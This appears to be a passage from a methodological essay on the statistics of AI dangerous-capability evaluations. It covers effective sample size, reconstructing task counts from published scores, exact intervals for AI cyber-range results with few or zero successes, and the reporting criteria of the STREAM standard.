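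Most of that range requires an r very close to zero. The effective sample size exceeds 525, half the maximum, only if r is below 0.035. At r = 0.3 it is 108. The per-task results that US AISI published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 Cybench tasks gave an r of about 0.87, at which the 1,050 attempts would be equivalent to 40 independent ones. A newer model may have a different r, but when a developer has made many attempts per task and published nothing else, the number of tasks is a much better guess at the effective sample size than the number of attempts.

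A negative r is possible but unusual. Suppose a tester tries each task once with each of five prompts, and exactly one prompt works on each task. The score is then 20% whichever tasks are in the suite. The attempts are more informative than the same number of independent ones, so the effective sample size is above NK.

### A standard error across tasks

The variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt is p(1−p), where p is the average success rate. Dividing it by the square of the published standard error (SE) gives

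effective sample size = p(1−p) / SE²

A reader can calculate the effective sample size from a published success rate and its standard error, without knowing N or K. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench, US AISI published a success rate of 26.5% with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. The effective sample size is therefore 0.265 × 0.735 / 0.066², or about 45, which matches the value calculated from the full table of per-task results.

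The reader has to know what the error bar represents. Someone who mistakes half the width of a 95% interval for one standard error will get an effective sample size 3.84 times too small, because that half-width is 1.96 standard errors and the calculation squares it. The opposite mistake makes the result 3.84 times too large.

The formula is also useless if the developer calculated the standard error by pooling the attempts, because it then returns NK, the total number of attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues warn against pooling, but the standard error they recommend for an agent's average score divides by the total number of attempts. In their test on the hardest GAIA level, GPT-5 answered 26 questions 64 times each and got 44.2% right. Their formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points for those 1,664 attempts. With the r of 0.63 that they measured, the attempts are equivalent to about 41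 independent ones, and the standard error is 7.8 points. An effective sample size almost equal to the number of attempts could mean that r is near zero, but pooling is the more likely explanation.

Partial credit causes a smaller problem. Scores between 0 and 1 vary less than passes and failures with the same average, so p(1−p) is larger than their variance and the formula overstates the effective sample size.

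Readers cannot always recover an effective sample size from well-labelled error bars. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. According to a caption, the bands come from 1,000 resamples of tasks and attempts and show the central 50% and 95% of the results. But the estimate comes from a fitted curve, so p(1−p) does not apply. The evidence at the top of the scale is easier to judge, because only six of the post's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

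### Two success rates from the same attempts

A report that gives both pass@1 and pass@2 contains enough information to calculate r. The share of tasks on which two attempts both fail is 1 − pass@2 on average. If every task were equally hard, that share would be (1−p)². Differences between tasks raise it, because a model that has failed a task once has probably met a hard one, and they raise it by exactly the between-task variance B. Dividing B by the total variance p(1−p) gives

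r = (1 − (1−p)² − pass@2) / (p(1−p))

If pass@1 is 30% and all tasks are equally hard, at least one of two attempts would succeed on 51% of tasks. If the published pass@2 is 40%, B is 0.51 − 0.40 = 0.11, and r is 0.11 / 0.21, or about 0.52. In the invented suite, pass@2 is 51% and r is 0 in case A, while pass@2 is 30% and r is 1 in case B.

Rounding the 40% to the nearest whole point has little effect on r, changing it by at most 0.024 either way. But the two rates have to come from the same tasks, prompts and limits. If pass@1 and pass@2 were measured under different token limits, r would reflect the difference in set-up as well as the correlation.

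Testers more often publish an average and the number of tasks the model solved at least once. These two figures determine r only if there were exactly two attempts per task, but they limit how much the task averages can vary, and therefore how large or small the standard error can be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 59% over ten attack scenarios and solved nine of them at least once. The standard error, calculated across the ten scenario averages, is therefore between 6.6 and 16.1 points. It is smallest if Astra succeeded equally often on all nine solved scenarios, and largest if it always succeeded on five, nearly always on a sixth and hardly ever on the other three.

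The same calculation works for an older result in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which also doesn't report the number of attempts. That model solved seven of Irregular's 11 scenarios at least once and averaged 26%, so its standard error was between 6.2 and 13.5 points. Neither calculation requires the number of attempts, because the spread of the task averages already includes chance variation between attempts.

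### Outcomes for each task

A reader who has the number of successes on every task can estimate r directly, in six steps. On the 40 Cybench tasks, for example, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in all ten attempts on eight tasks, in none on 27, and in nine, seven, four, four and two on the other five.

1. Average the 40 success rates. This gives p = 0.265.
2. For each task, multiply the success rate by the failure rate and by K/(K−1), here 10/9. The correction is needed because a small number of attempts understates how much outcomes vary. Only the five mixed tasks contribute. The average over all 40 tasks is the within-task variance, W = 0.026.
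3. Calculate the variance of the 40 success rates, dividing by N−1. This gives 0.176.
4. Subtract W/K, the part of that variance that comes from luck. This leaves the between-task variance, B = 0.173.
5. Divide B by B + W. This gives r = 0.87.
6. Put r into the effective-sample-size formula. This gives 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.87), or about 45.

The subtraction in step 4 makes little difference with ten attempts and such consistent results, but it can matter a lot with fewer attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues omit it from their printed formula for the between-task variance. With their 64 attempts per question, the omission adds at most about 0.015 to r. With five attempts per task, it would give an r of about 0.17 when the true value is zero.

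An estimate of r has its own error, which depends mostly on the number of tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues advise aiming for a standard error of 0.03 or less. A standard approximation for large samples puts the standard error of r at

(1−r)(1+(K−1)r) × √(2 / (K(K−1)(N−1)))

With five attempts per task and a true r of 0.72, a tester would need just over 130 tasks to meet that target. Few dangerous-capability suites are that large. But the effective sample size is not very sensitive to r when r is high. For 21 tasks with five attempts each, raising r from 0.57 to 0.87 only lowers the effective sample size from 32 to 23.

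### The whole numbers behind a percentage

Sometimes a developer leaves out even the number of tasks or attempts. A reader may still be able to work out that number from a percentage, because the percentage is usually one whole number divided by another.

Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced this kind of check in psychology with *The GRIM Test* (granularity-related inconsistency of means). If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so if the published average is 3.48, either the average or the number of people is wrong. Brown and Heathers start from a stated sample size and test the average. A reader of a model report can do the reverse, starting from the scores and looking for sample sizes that could have produced them.

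A reader can test a possible denominator by checking whether some whole number of successes divided by it rounds to the reported score. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test of 20 research and engineering problems. The best of three models scored 5.8%. One success in 20 would be 5% and two would be 10%, so OpenAI must have averaged over repeated attempts. If every problem had the same number of attempts, the smallest number that would fit is six per problem, with seven successes in 120 attempts. The only information OpenAI gives in the card about attempts is that it grades each solution "pass@1".

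The same card reports a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5 on the 41 bugs in OpenAI's research debugging test. Solving 20 bugs would give 48.8% and solving 21 would give 51.2%, so the score isn't a simple share of the 41 bugs. The card also mentions six additional alignment-auditing tasks, but no whole number out of the combined 47 gives 50.5% either. Partial credit or averaging over attempts could explain the score, but this arithmetic can't show which explanation is right.

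Rounding limits the check because a score given to one decimal place fits every denominator of 1,000 or more, and a whole percentage fits every denominator of 100 or more. A single score with one decimal place also fits many smaller denominators by chance. Around D = 100, about one arbitrary score in ten fits. Several scores on the same suite are much more informative because one denominator has to fit them all. Around D = 100, four unrelated scores would all fit by chance about once in 10,000 times.

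Any multiple of a denominator that fits exactly also fits, so the check finds the smallest possible sample more reliably than the actual one. It also can't distinguish 21 tasks with five attempts each from 35 tasks with three, because both total 105 attempts. The check doesn't work with partial credit, and unequal numbers of attempts complicate it because the task averages then have different denominators. Unequal attempts may become more common now that AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough. That is a sensible use of computing time, but it makes publishing the number of attempts at each task more important.

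### The UK institute's expert-level cyber scores

AISI's post on its tests of GPT-5.5 gives four models' average pass rates on expert-level cyber tasks: 71.4% ± 8.0, 68.6% ± 8.7, 52.4% ± 9.8 and 48.6% ± 10.0. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the whole suite had 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. These scores and error bars are a good test of whether a reader can recover the effective sample size, because other documents by AISI and OpenAI give enough detail about the design to check the result. Neither organisation has published the effective sample sizes and correlations below, which are calculated from those published figures.

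The smallest denominator that fits all four scores is 105. The table assumes 21 tasks with five attempts each and shows what each interpretation of the ± would imply.

| Score | Successes in 105 | Effective sample size if ± is one standard error | r | Effective sample size if ± is half a 95% interval | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% ± 8.0 | 75 | 32 | 0.57 | 122 | −0.04 |
| 68.6% ± 8.7 | 72 | 28 | 0.67 | 109 | −0.01 |
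| 52.4% ± 9.8 | 55 | 26 | 0.76 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 48.6% ± 10.0 | 51 | 25 | 0.80 | 96 | 0.02 |

If each ± is half a 95% interval, r is almost exactly zero for all four models. Each model would then have to find all the expert tasks about equally hard, which is very unlikely when the tasks cover reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography and other skills. Pooling the attempts would also produce an r near zero. If each ± is one standard error, the values of r are in the range that other agent tests have shown. So a reader with only the four scores should prefer the standard-error interpretation, but couldn't be certain of it or of the split into 21 tasks and five attempts.

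Readers can infer most of the design from AISI's other posts. A caption in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that every model's results on practitioner and expert tasks are averaged over five runs. With five attempts per task, a denominator of 105 implies 21 tasks. The next multiple of five that fits all four scores is 185, which would require 37 expert-level tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 tasks and gives the tiers for 70 of them, including eight at expert level. Even if the other 26 were all expert-level, the suite would have only 34.

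OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes results from AISI's expert tier and confirms both guesses. It gives pass@5 as well as pass@1:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |

With five attempts at each task, the denominator of pass@5 is the number of tasks. A score of 90.5% is 19 out of 21, because no other number of tasks below 42 gives a fraction that rounds to 90.5%. The 71.4% score is 15 out of 21.

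OpenAI's card also shows what the ± means, although the card doesn't label the symbol where it gives these scores. Both documents report GPT-5.4's pass@1 as 52.4%, but AISI's post gives ± 9.8 and OpenAI's card gives ± 19.2. Since 1.96 × 9.8 is 19.2, AISI printed one standard error and OpenAI printed half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The two pass@5 error bars confirm this, because the standard error across tasks for 15 solved out of 21 is 10.1 points, and 1.96 times that is 19.8.

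A reader who had only the card might take the 19.2 for one standard error. The formula would then give an effective sample size of about seven, well below the 21 tasks. If the tasks are unrelated and the standard error is correctly labelled, the value should fall between N and NK, apart from small-sample error, so a result of seven should make the reader doubt the label.

### From an error bar to the tasks behind it

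The published figures for GPT-5.4 allow a reader to go further and almost reconstruct the per-task outcomes. The standard error across tasks depends on the sum of the squared success counts. With 55 successes over 21 tasks and an error bar that rounds to 19.2, that sum has to be between 244.3 and 245.3, so it is 245. The pass@5 score adds that six tasks had no successes. Only two distributions satisfy all of these conditions:

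| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks, first possibility | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Number of tasks, second possibility | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.4 therefore solved eight or nine of the 21 tasks on every attempt, six on no attempt, and the other six or seven on some attempts. Both possible distributions have the same total and sum of squares, so both give an r of 0.72 and an effective sample size of 27. The shorter calculation from the score and standard error gave an r of 0.76 and an effective sample size of 26. It was slightly off because p(1−p) underestimates the total variance when there are only 21 tasks.

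Both distributions also give a pass@2 of 59.5%. If AISI or OpenAI had published that number, a reader could have used the formula for two success rates to get an r of 0.71 without any reconstruction.

Applying the same steps to GPT-5.5 leaves four possible distributions, all with an r of about 0.50 and an effective sample size of about 35. The 66.7% that OpenAI reports for this model matches none of the four scores in AISI's post, so the two documents probably describe different snapshots or different sets of attempts. AISI had access to two versions for its pre-release tests, one representative of the launch model and one with fewer refusals.

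For GPT-5.4, 105 attempts give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 72%. A reader who treated the attempts as independent would get 43% to 62%. In OpenAI's card, AISI judges GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its narrow cyber tasks but adds that its lead is "within the margin of error". The recovered figures help explain why a suite with more than 100 attempts at its hardest level can't separate the leading models.

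The reconstruction shows how many tasks GPT-5.4 solved five times, but not which ones, so a reader can't match its results with GPT-5.5's to make the paired comparison that made the US AISI table useful. The reconstruction also relied on an error bar with one decimal place, a pass@5 score and two organisations that happened to publish the same result differently. AISI's earlier score for Claude Mythos Preview, a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, is more typical. The post states that there were five attempts per task but gives neither an error bar nor the number of tasks. The score can't confirm a denominator of 105, because that denominator is consistent with every whole percentage. If the same 21 tasks were used, the effective sample size was between 21 and 105 and the standard error was between 4.3 and 9.7 percentage points.

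### A single task

A reader can't estimate the variance between tasks from a single task, because step 3 above would divide by zero. The eight attempts at Anthropic's RNA design problem could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from one to eight independent attempts at problems of that kind.

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, raise the same problem. In "The Last Ones", a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version in six of ten. Because all the attempts were on one network, they provide good evidence of how often the model succeeds there but very little evidence of how often it would succeed against another network with similar weaknesses.

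Ten attempts per version are few, even for a comparison on the same network. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. The claim that the newer version is better has other support, because it was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

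Counting the 32 steps as 32 tasks would be a mistake, because a model that gets stuck on step 7 never reaches step 8, and its failure on the later steps doesn't show whether it could have done them. Early Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, which is useful for seeing how far it got, but 320 recorded steps across ten attempts are not 320 independent pieces of evidence. AISI publishes the range from the worst attempt to the best, which at least treats the attempt as the unit of measurement.

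A second task makes it possible to calculate a variance, but an estimate from two tasks is nearly useless. AISI doesn't use its two ranges to estimate time horizons, and when comparing open and closed models, it treats them as weaker evidence than its larger set of narrow tasks.

### Related tasks

Every calculation so far has treated tasks as unrelated, which makes N the smallest possible effective sample size. The effective sample size can fall below N if tasks share a piece of software, a type of vulnerability or a trick that solves several of them.

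Suppose AISI's 21 expert tasks consisted of seven groups of three, and GPT-5.4's success rates on tasks in the same group had a correlation of 0.5. The between-task part of the variance would double, and the effective sample size would drop from 27 to about 14. But 21 tasks without such groups could have produced exactly the same scores, error bars, pass@5 figure and table of outcomes, so a reader could not distinguish the two cases using any of the methods above.

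Resampling accounts for related tasks only if the evaluator knows how they are grouped, as METR does with its task families. AISI's caption for its time horizons mentions only tasks and attempts, so its uncertainty bands would be too narrow if the tasks are closely related. Per-task outcomes help a reader estimate the effective sample size only if each row also identifies the task's group.

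## What can a reader conclude from few or no successes?

Long tasks take a lot of work to build and run, so evaluators often have only one of each kind and run the model on it about ten times. The best documented example is AISI's 32-step network attack, "The Last Ones". The simulated network has about 20 computers on four subnets. The model starts without login credentials and has to reach a protected database.

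After Claude Mythos Preview's first result in April 2026, other models completed the attack too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes AISI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Attack completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
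| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, later report (May) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, calculated from the published counts. They are called exact because they use the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower limit is the success rate at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The intervals assume that attempts on this network are independent and have the same chance of success.

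### Three of ten against six of ten

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack twice as often as the early one, but two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much 37% of the time. This figure, called a p-value, comes from Fisher's exact test, which treats any nine of the 20 attempts as equally likely to be the successful ones. Of the 167,960 ways to choose nine attempts from 20, 31,060 give the early version three successes or fewer, and another 31,060 give it six or more.

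Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version succeeds in 6 of 10. The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two versions are equally good. An approximate 95% interval for the change in success rate (Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals) runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. The newer version would have needed nine successes for a p-value below 0.05. If the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, a test with ten attempts per version would give a p-value that low only about one time in eight.

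To detect that difference 80% of the time, AISI would need about 50 attempts per version. AISI estimates that one attempt using the full budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 50 attempts would cost about $4,250. Mythos Preview is more expensive, and pre-release tests are often short, but the price of computing alone does not explain a limit of ten attempts.

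The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial-control range, three times, which strengthens the case for an improvement. The early version never completed it, but AISI does not say how many attempts that version made. If it also made ten, an exact test combining the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer version is probably better, but by how much is very uncertain.

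### Two results for GPT-5.5

Digital Watch reported AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, but AISI's May post on the pace of progress gives 3 of 10. In that post, AISI explains that the Mythos Preview result comes from a newer version, but it doesn't explain the change for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* labels OpenAI's model in the May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber", which suggests that AISI may have tested a different variant. However, AISI's own text calls it GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's July card still uses 2 of 10. The reason for the difference is therefore unclear from the published posts.

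Chance could easily explain the difference between the two results if AISI made ten new attempts. But a reader shouldn't add the results to get 5 of 20, because that may count some or all of the attempts twice.

The discrepancy between GPT-5.5's two published results on The Last Ones, 2 of 10 and 3 of 10, matters more when GPT-5.5 is the baseline for a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7 of 10 has a p-value of 0.07 when compared with the first result and 0.18 when compared with the second. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI applies Fisher's exact test to the rates at which two models produce disallowed content, and treats p-values below 0.1 as significant. By that standard, Sol's improvement is significant only when compared with the first result.

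Other results in the card also favour Sol. On AISI's expert-level tasks, Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6. On a third range, "Doing Life", Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in one. Neither gap is convincing alone, but it would be a mistake to treat each one as showing no difference, since all three favour Sol.

### An upper limit from zero successes

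Before May, no model had completed Cooling Tower. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1−p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts the limit is 26%. This is a one-sided 95% limit, meaning that all of the allowed 5% error is on one side. (A two-sided interval for 0 of 10 leaves only 2.5% above its upper end, which puts that end at 31%.)

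For larger n, the limit is about 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × log(1−p) = log 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and log(1−p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Ten failures in ten attempts don't rule out a capability that would matter to a defender. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten, but an attacker who can run it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

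A score of zero on a small number of challenges can look more informative than it is. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. Sol solved 11% of the "Easy" challenges (5 of 44) and 0% of the "Elite" ones (0 of 9). OpenAI gives these counts in a caption. If Sol's true success rate on Elite challenges were also 11%, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of solving none of the nine. The upper limit for the Elite rate is 28%. Elite challenges are very likely harder than Easy ones, but these nine results are poor evidence of that.

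The most important zero in that card comes from the test OpenAI used to rule out its Critical level for cybersecurity. Sol looked for vulnerabilities in widely used, hardened software and produced no working exploit of critical severity in any of the projects. OpenAI describes campaigns lasting several days but doesn't say how many projects or campaigns there were, so a reader can't calculate an upper limit on Sol's success rate. OpenAI also bases its conclusion on how Sol failed. Sol found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control, but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

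### Zero successes over many tasks

Suppose a developer reports no successes in 200 attempts, ten at each of 20 tasks. If the 200 attempts are independent, the upper limit on the average success rate is 1.5%. If the effective sample size is only 20, the limit is 14%.

The limits differ so much because a capability may be concentrated in a few tasks. If the model always succeeds on one task in ten of this kind and always fails on the rest, a suite of 20 tasks has about a 12% chance of including none that it can solve. All 200 attempts would then fail, as would any further attempts at those tasks. If the model instead had a 10% chance of success on every attempt, its average success rate would be the same, but 200 failures in a row would be practically impossible.

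A reader can't tell from the results alone which limit to use. With no successes, the variance is zero both between tasks and within them, so the estimated correlation between attempts at the same task is undefined (zero divided by zero). A reader could instead use a correlation from another model or suite. If it were 0.5, for example, the effective sample size would be about 36 and the limit roughly 8%.

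A reader who doesn't want to assume a correlation from elsewhere can calculate a limit from the number of tasks alone. The chance of failing every attempt at a task is never more than the chance of failing the first one, so with 20 unrelated tasks the true 95% limit can't be higher than 14%. The 1.5% limit is still valid for the average success rate over these same 20 tasks, even if they differ in difficulty, but it is consistent with the model solving one of them about a quarter of the time.

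UK AISI / CAISI's results for Kimi K3 include a zero from a larger set of tasks. On ExploitBench, the model achieved arbitrary code execution on none of 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models averaged 20. If the 41 are unrelated, the upper limit on the model's success rate for vulnerabilities of that kind is 7%. The gap between 0 and 20 is also far too large to be due to chance, unlike most of the differences on The Last Ones.

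### How far the failed attempts got

When two models both fail to complete a task, the number of steps each completed can still show a difference between them. In its April post, AISI reports ten attempts at The Last Ones by Claude Opus 4.6 and ten by the much older GPT-4o. Neither model completed it, so both have the same upper limit of 26% on their success rate. But Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while GPT-4o stalled early, though GPT-4o had only a tenth of the token budget.

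Readers can also use the averages to see how close the failed attempts came to completing the attack. Early Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, including three attempts that completed all 32, so its seven failed attempts averaged 17 or 18. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps with one complete attack, so its other nine attempts averaged about 15, less than half as many steps as its one success.

Steps vary in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of 32 may not be halfway to a complete attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses AISI's grouping of the steps into nine milestones, and a model's percentage can change depending on whether steps or milestones are counted. AISI also points out that a model could stall because its hacking skills are weak or because it can't keep a long plan going.

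What zero successes mean depends on where the model got stuck. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has seven steps, and both GPT-5.5 and early Mythos Preview failed on the ordinary IT steps that come first. Their failures therefore don't show that they were bad at attacking industrial controls, as AISI noted about Mythos Preview.

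GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Doing Life, which gives an upper limit of 26% on its success rate for the whole attack. Only three attempts reached step 21, and all three failed to finish, so the upper limit for the last part is much higher, at 63%. A modest improvement earlier in the attack would give the model many more chances to complete the last part.

Sol's results also show that performance on one network may be a poor guide to performance on another. Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts and Doing Life in none, a difference with a p-value of 0.003. Doing Life has anti-virus software on every machine and some older protocols disabled, but the card describes the two as similarly difficult overall.

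### Attempts, budgets and stopping rules

Whether a model records zero successes also depends on how much computing it could use. For Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models, AISI's averages on The Last Ones cover 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. None of the three models completed the attack. The upper limit on the success rate is 18% at the smaller budget and 45% at the larger one. The larger budget is closer to what a well-funded attacker might use. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected it to improve further with more, so some failed attempts may have just run out of budget.

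Readers also need to know why the testers stopped. If testers stop at the first success and report one success out of the attempts made, a model with a true success rate of 10% will score 26% on average. Stopping when the estimate looks precise instead produces scores that are too low. The ordinary standard error is zero after a few straight failures, so a tester relying on it would stop almost at once. The upper limit is still valid after such a stop, but only if it is calculated from the number of attempts actually made, and five failures are much weaker evidence than failures in all 50 attempts that the tester may have planned.

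Discarding attempts can also hide successes. Suppose testers run ten attempts and, if any succeed, find a fault in the set-up and start again, up to twice. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would then have a published result of 0 out of 10 about 72% of the time, compared with 35% if the first ten attempts had counted.

The upper limit applies only to the tested model, tools, budget and network. Real networks may be harder to attack than The Last Ones, which gives the model initial access, contains a deliberate path to the database, and has no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's one success in ten therefore shows that it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network, but the 45% upper limit does not estimate the risk to a company with a security team.

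## What does the STREAM standard ask for, and how do reports measure up?

Developers largely decide for themselves which numbers to report alongside a dangerous-capability score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common list of what to report for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Seven of its eight authors work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, a policy research centre, and the eighth is independent. They revised their drafts after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

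### A critique of the o1-preview tests

STREAM grew out of a checklist by Luca Righetti, one of its authors, who used it on the blog Planned Obsolescence in late 2024. OpenAI had cited three multiple-choice tests as evidence that its o1-preview model could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether the model had clearly failed it. The tests would support OpenAI's claim only if both answers were yes.

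The final model scored 81% on ProtocolQA, which asks about errors in laboratory protocols. The benchmark's creators had found that experts with access to Google scored about 79%, but OpenAI left that figure out. On a test of tacit knowledge, a near-final version of the model scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%. OpenAI gave no expert score for this test and called the gain non-trivial, but Righetti thought it looked trivial. If the errors in the two scores were independent, a gap of 2.4 points would be less than one standard error even on a test of 500 questions.

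The third test, Cloning Scenarios, was the only one with a clear gap. Experts scored 60%, o1-preview scored 39.4%, and random guessing would score 20%. Righetti noticed that four of the five results OpenAI reported were exactly 39.4%, and wondered whether something was wrong with the measurement. He said the dataset had 41 questions, but 16 correct answers out of 41 would be 39.0% and 17 would be 41.5%. The smallest number of questions that could produce 39.4% is 33, with 13 correct, so OpenAI may have used only 33 of the questions. Each question would then be worth about three percentage points, and ties between models would be fairly common. Repeated attempts at all 41 questions could also produce 39.4%, and a reader can't tell which explanation is right without the number of questions and attempts.

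Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough for him to criticise, and said that other companies published much less about their methods.

### Twenty-eight criteria and three grades

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other scores used for comparison, and the developer's conclusions. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and usually some further details. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing for less. Most of the criteria apply to each test separately. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer that uses a language model as the grader does not have to describe human graders.

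McCaslin and colleagues limit the standard to benchmarks, so it doesn't cover red-teaming exercises or trials that measure how much a model helps people. The information has to be in the model report itself. The grade concerns only the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a poor test by describing it fully.

Four of the criteria deal directly with the statistics of a score.

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
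|---|---|---|
| 2(i) Number of tasks | the number of distinct questions or tasks the model attempted | if they came from a longer test, the length of that test and how the evaluator chose them |
| 4(i) Summary statistic | the most suitable statistic, in text or a chart | a printed number, and a reason if the statistic is not an average success rate or similar |
| 4(ii) Uncertainty and runs | a suitable measure, such as a standard error, or a confidence interval with its confidence level | a printed number, and the number of evaluation runs behind the score |
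| 5(i-b) Human performance | a summary statistic for the human participants | its uncertainty, printed numbers, and any important differences between the human test and the model's |

A run in 4(ii) is normally one pass through the whole test, so ten runs mean ten attempts at each task. A report that gives an interval but not the number of runs gets half a point, and one that gives only the number of runs gets none. The rule for human results is looser, since an average with no error bar still meets the minimum in 5(i-b).

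Two other criteria help a reader interpret a score. Under 3(iii), developers state how they sampled answers, for instance pass@1 or the best of five. For full credit under 4(iii), they must confirm whether the score they reported is the highest they obtained under any conditions.

### What full marks leave out

A developer that follows these criteria reports the number of tasks, the number of attempts and how it combined them, but it does not have to publish per-task outcomes or explain what its error bar covers. McCaslin and colleagues describe a plot of all the results as "encouraged, but not necessary". They also don't ask for an error bar that accounts for related tasks, although they cite Miller's paper on error bars when explaining why the number of questions matters.

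In case B of the invented suite, the model always solves the same six of 20 tasks. Three evaluators could report this result as 30% ± 0, 30% ± 6 and 30% ± 20, depending on whether their error bars covered repeated runs, pooled attempts or the choice of tasks. Each could use the label "95% confidence interval, ten runs". STREAM lets evaluators choose the measure and encourages them to explain their choice only when it is unusual. A grader might question the zero-width interval, but could reasonably give the other two the same mark.

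A report can also meet STREAM's criterion 2(i) in full while treating related tasks as independent. STREAM's sample text for that criterion describes 48 questions with an average of six laboratory steps each, and its sample text for another criterion awards one point per step. If the steps within a question tend to be right or wrong together, an evaluator who followed both samples and treated the roughly 288 steps as independent could report a standard error about 2.4 times too small.

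The rubric can also undervalue better evidence. A developer that printed the result of every attempt but no error bar would get no credit for 4(ii), even though readers could calculate any error bar they needed. Linking to a data file, as METR does, would not count either, because the file is outside the report. The single-document rule is useful because it stops developers from scattering important details across several papers, but a grader could require the main figures in the report and still give credit for linked data.

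### The sample interval

McCaslin and colleagues provide sample text for every criterion, using invented models and numbers. In the sample for 4(i), the model has a mean score of 47.3%, a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a best run of 68.8%. In the sample for 4(ii), the same mean has a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs of the full benchmark.

The standard does not show how the interval was calculated, but the numbers given are enough to work it out. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 2.6 points. The printed interval extends 5.2 points each way, which is two standard errors (a multiplier of 1.96 would give 5.1). It therefore reflects variation between repeated runs of the same questions, but not variation from the choice of questions. The wording in STREAM's fill-in template, "CI or uncertainty metric across number full benchmark runs", leads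 developers towards the same kind of interval.

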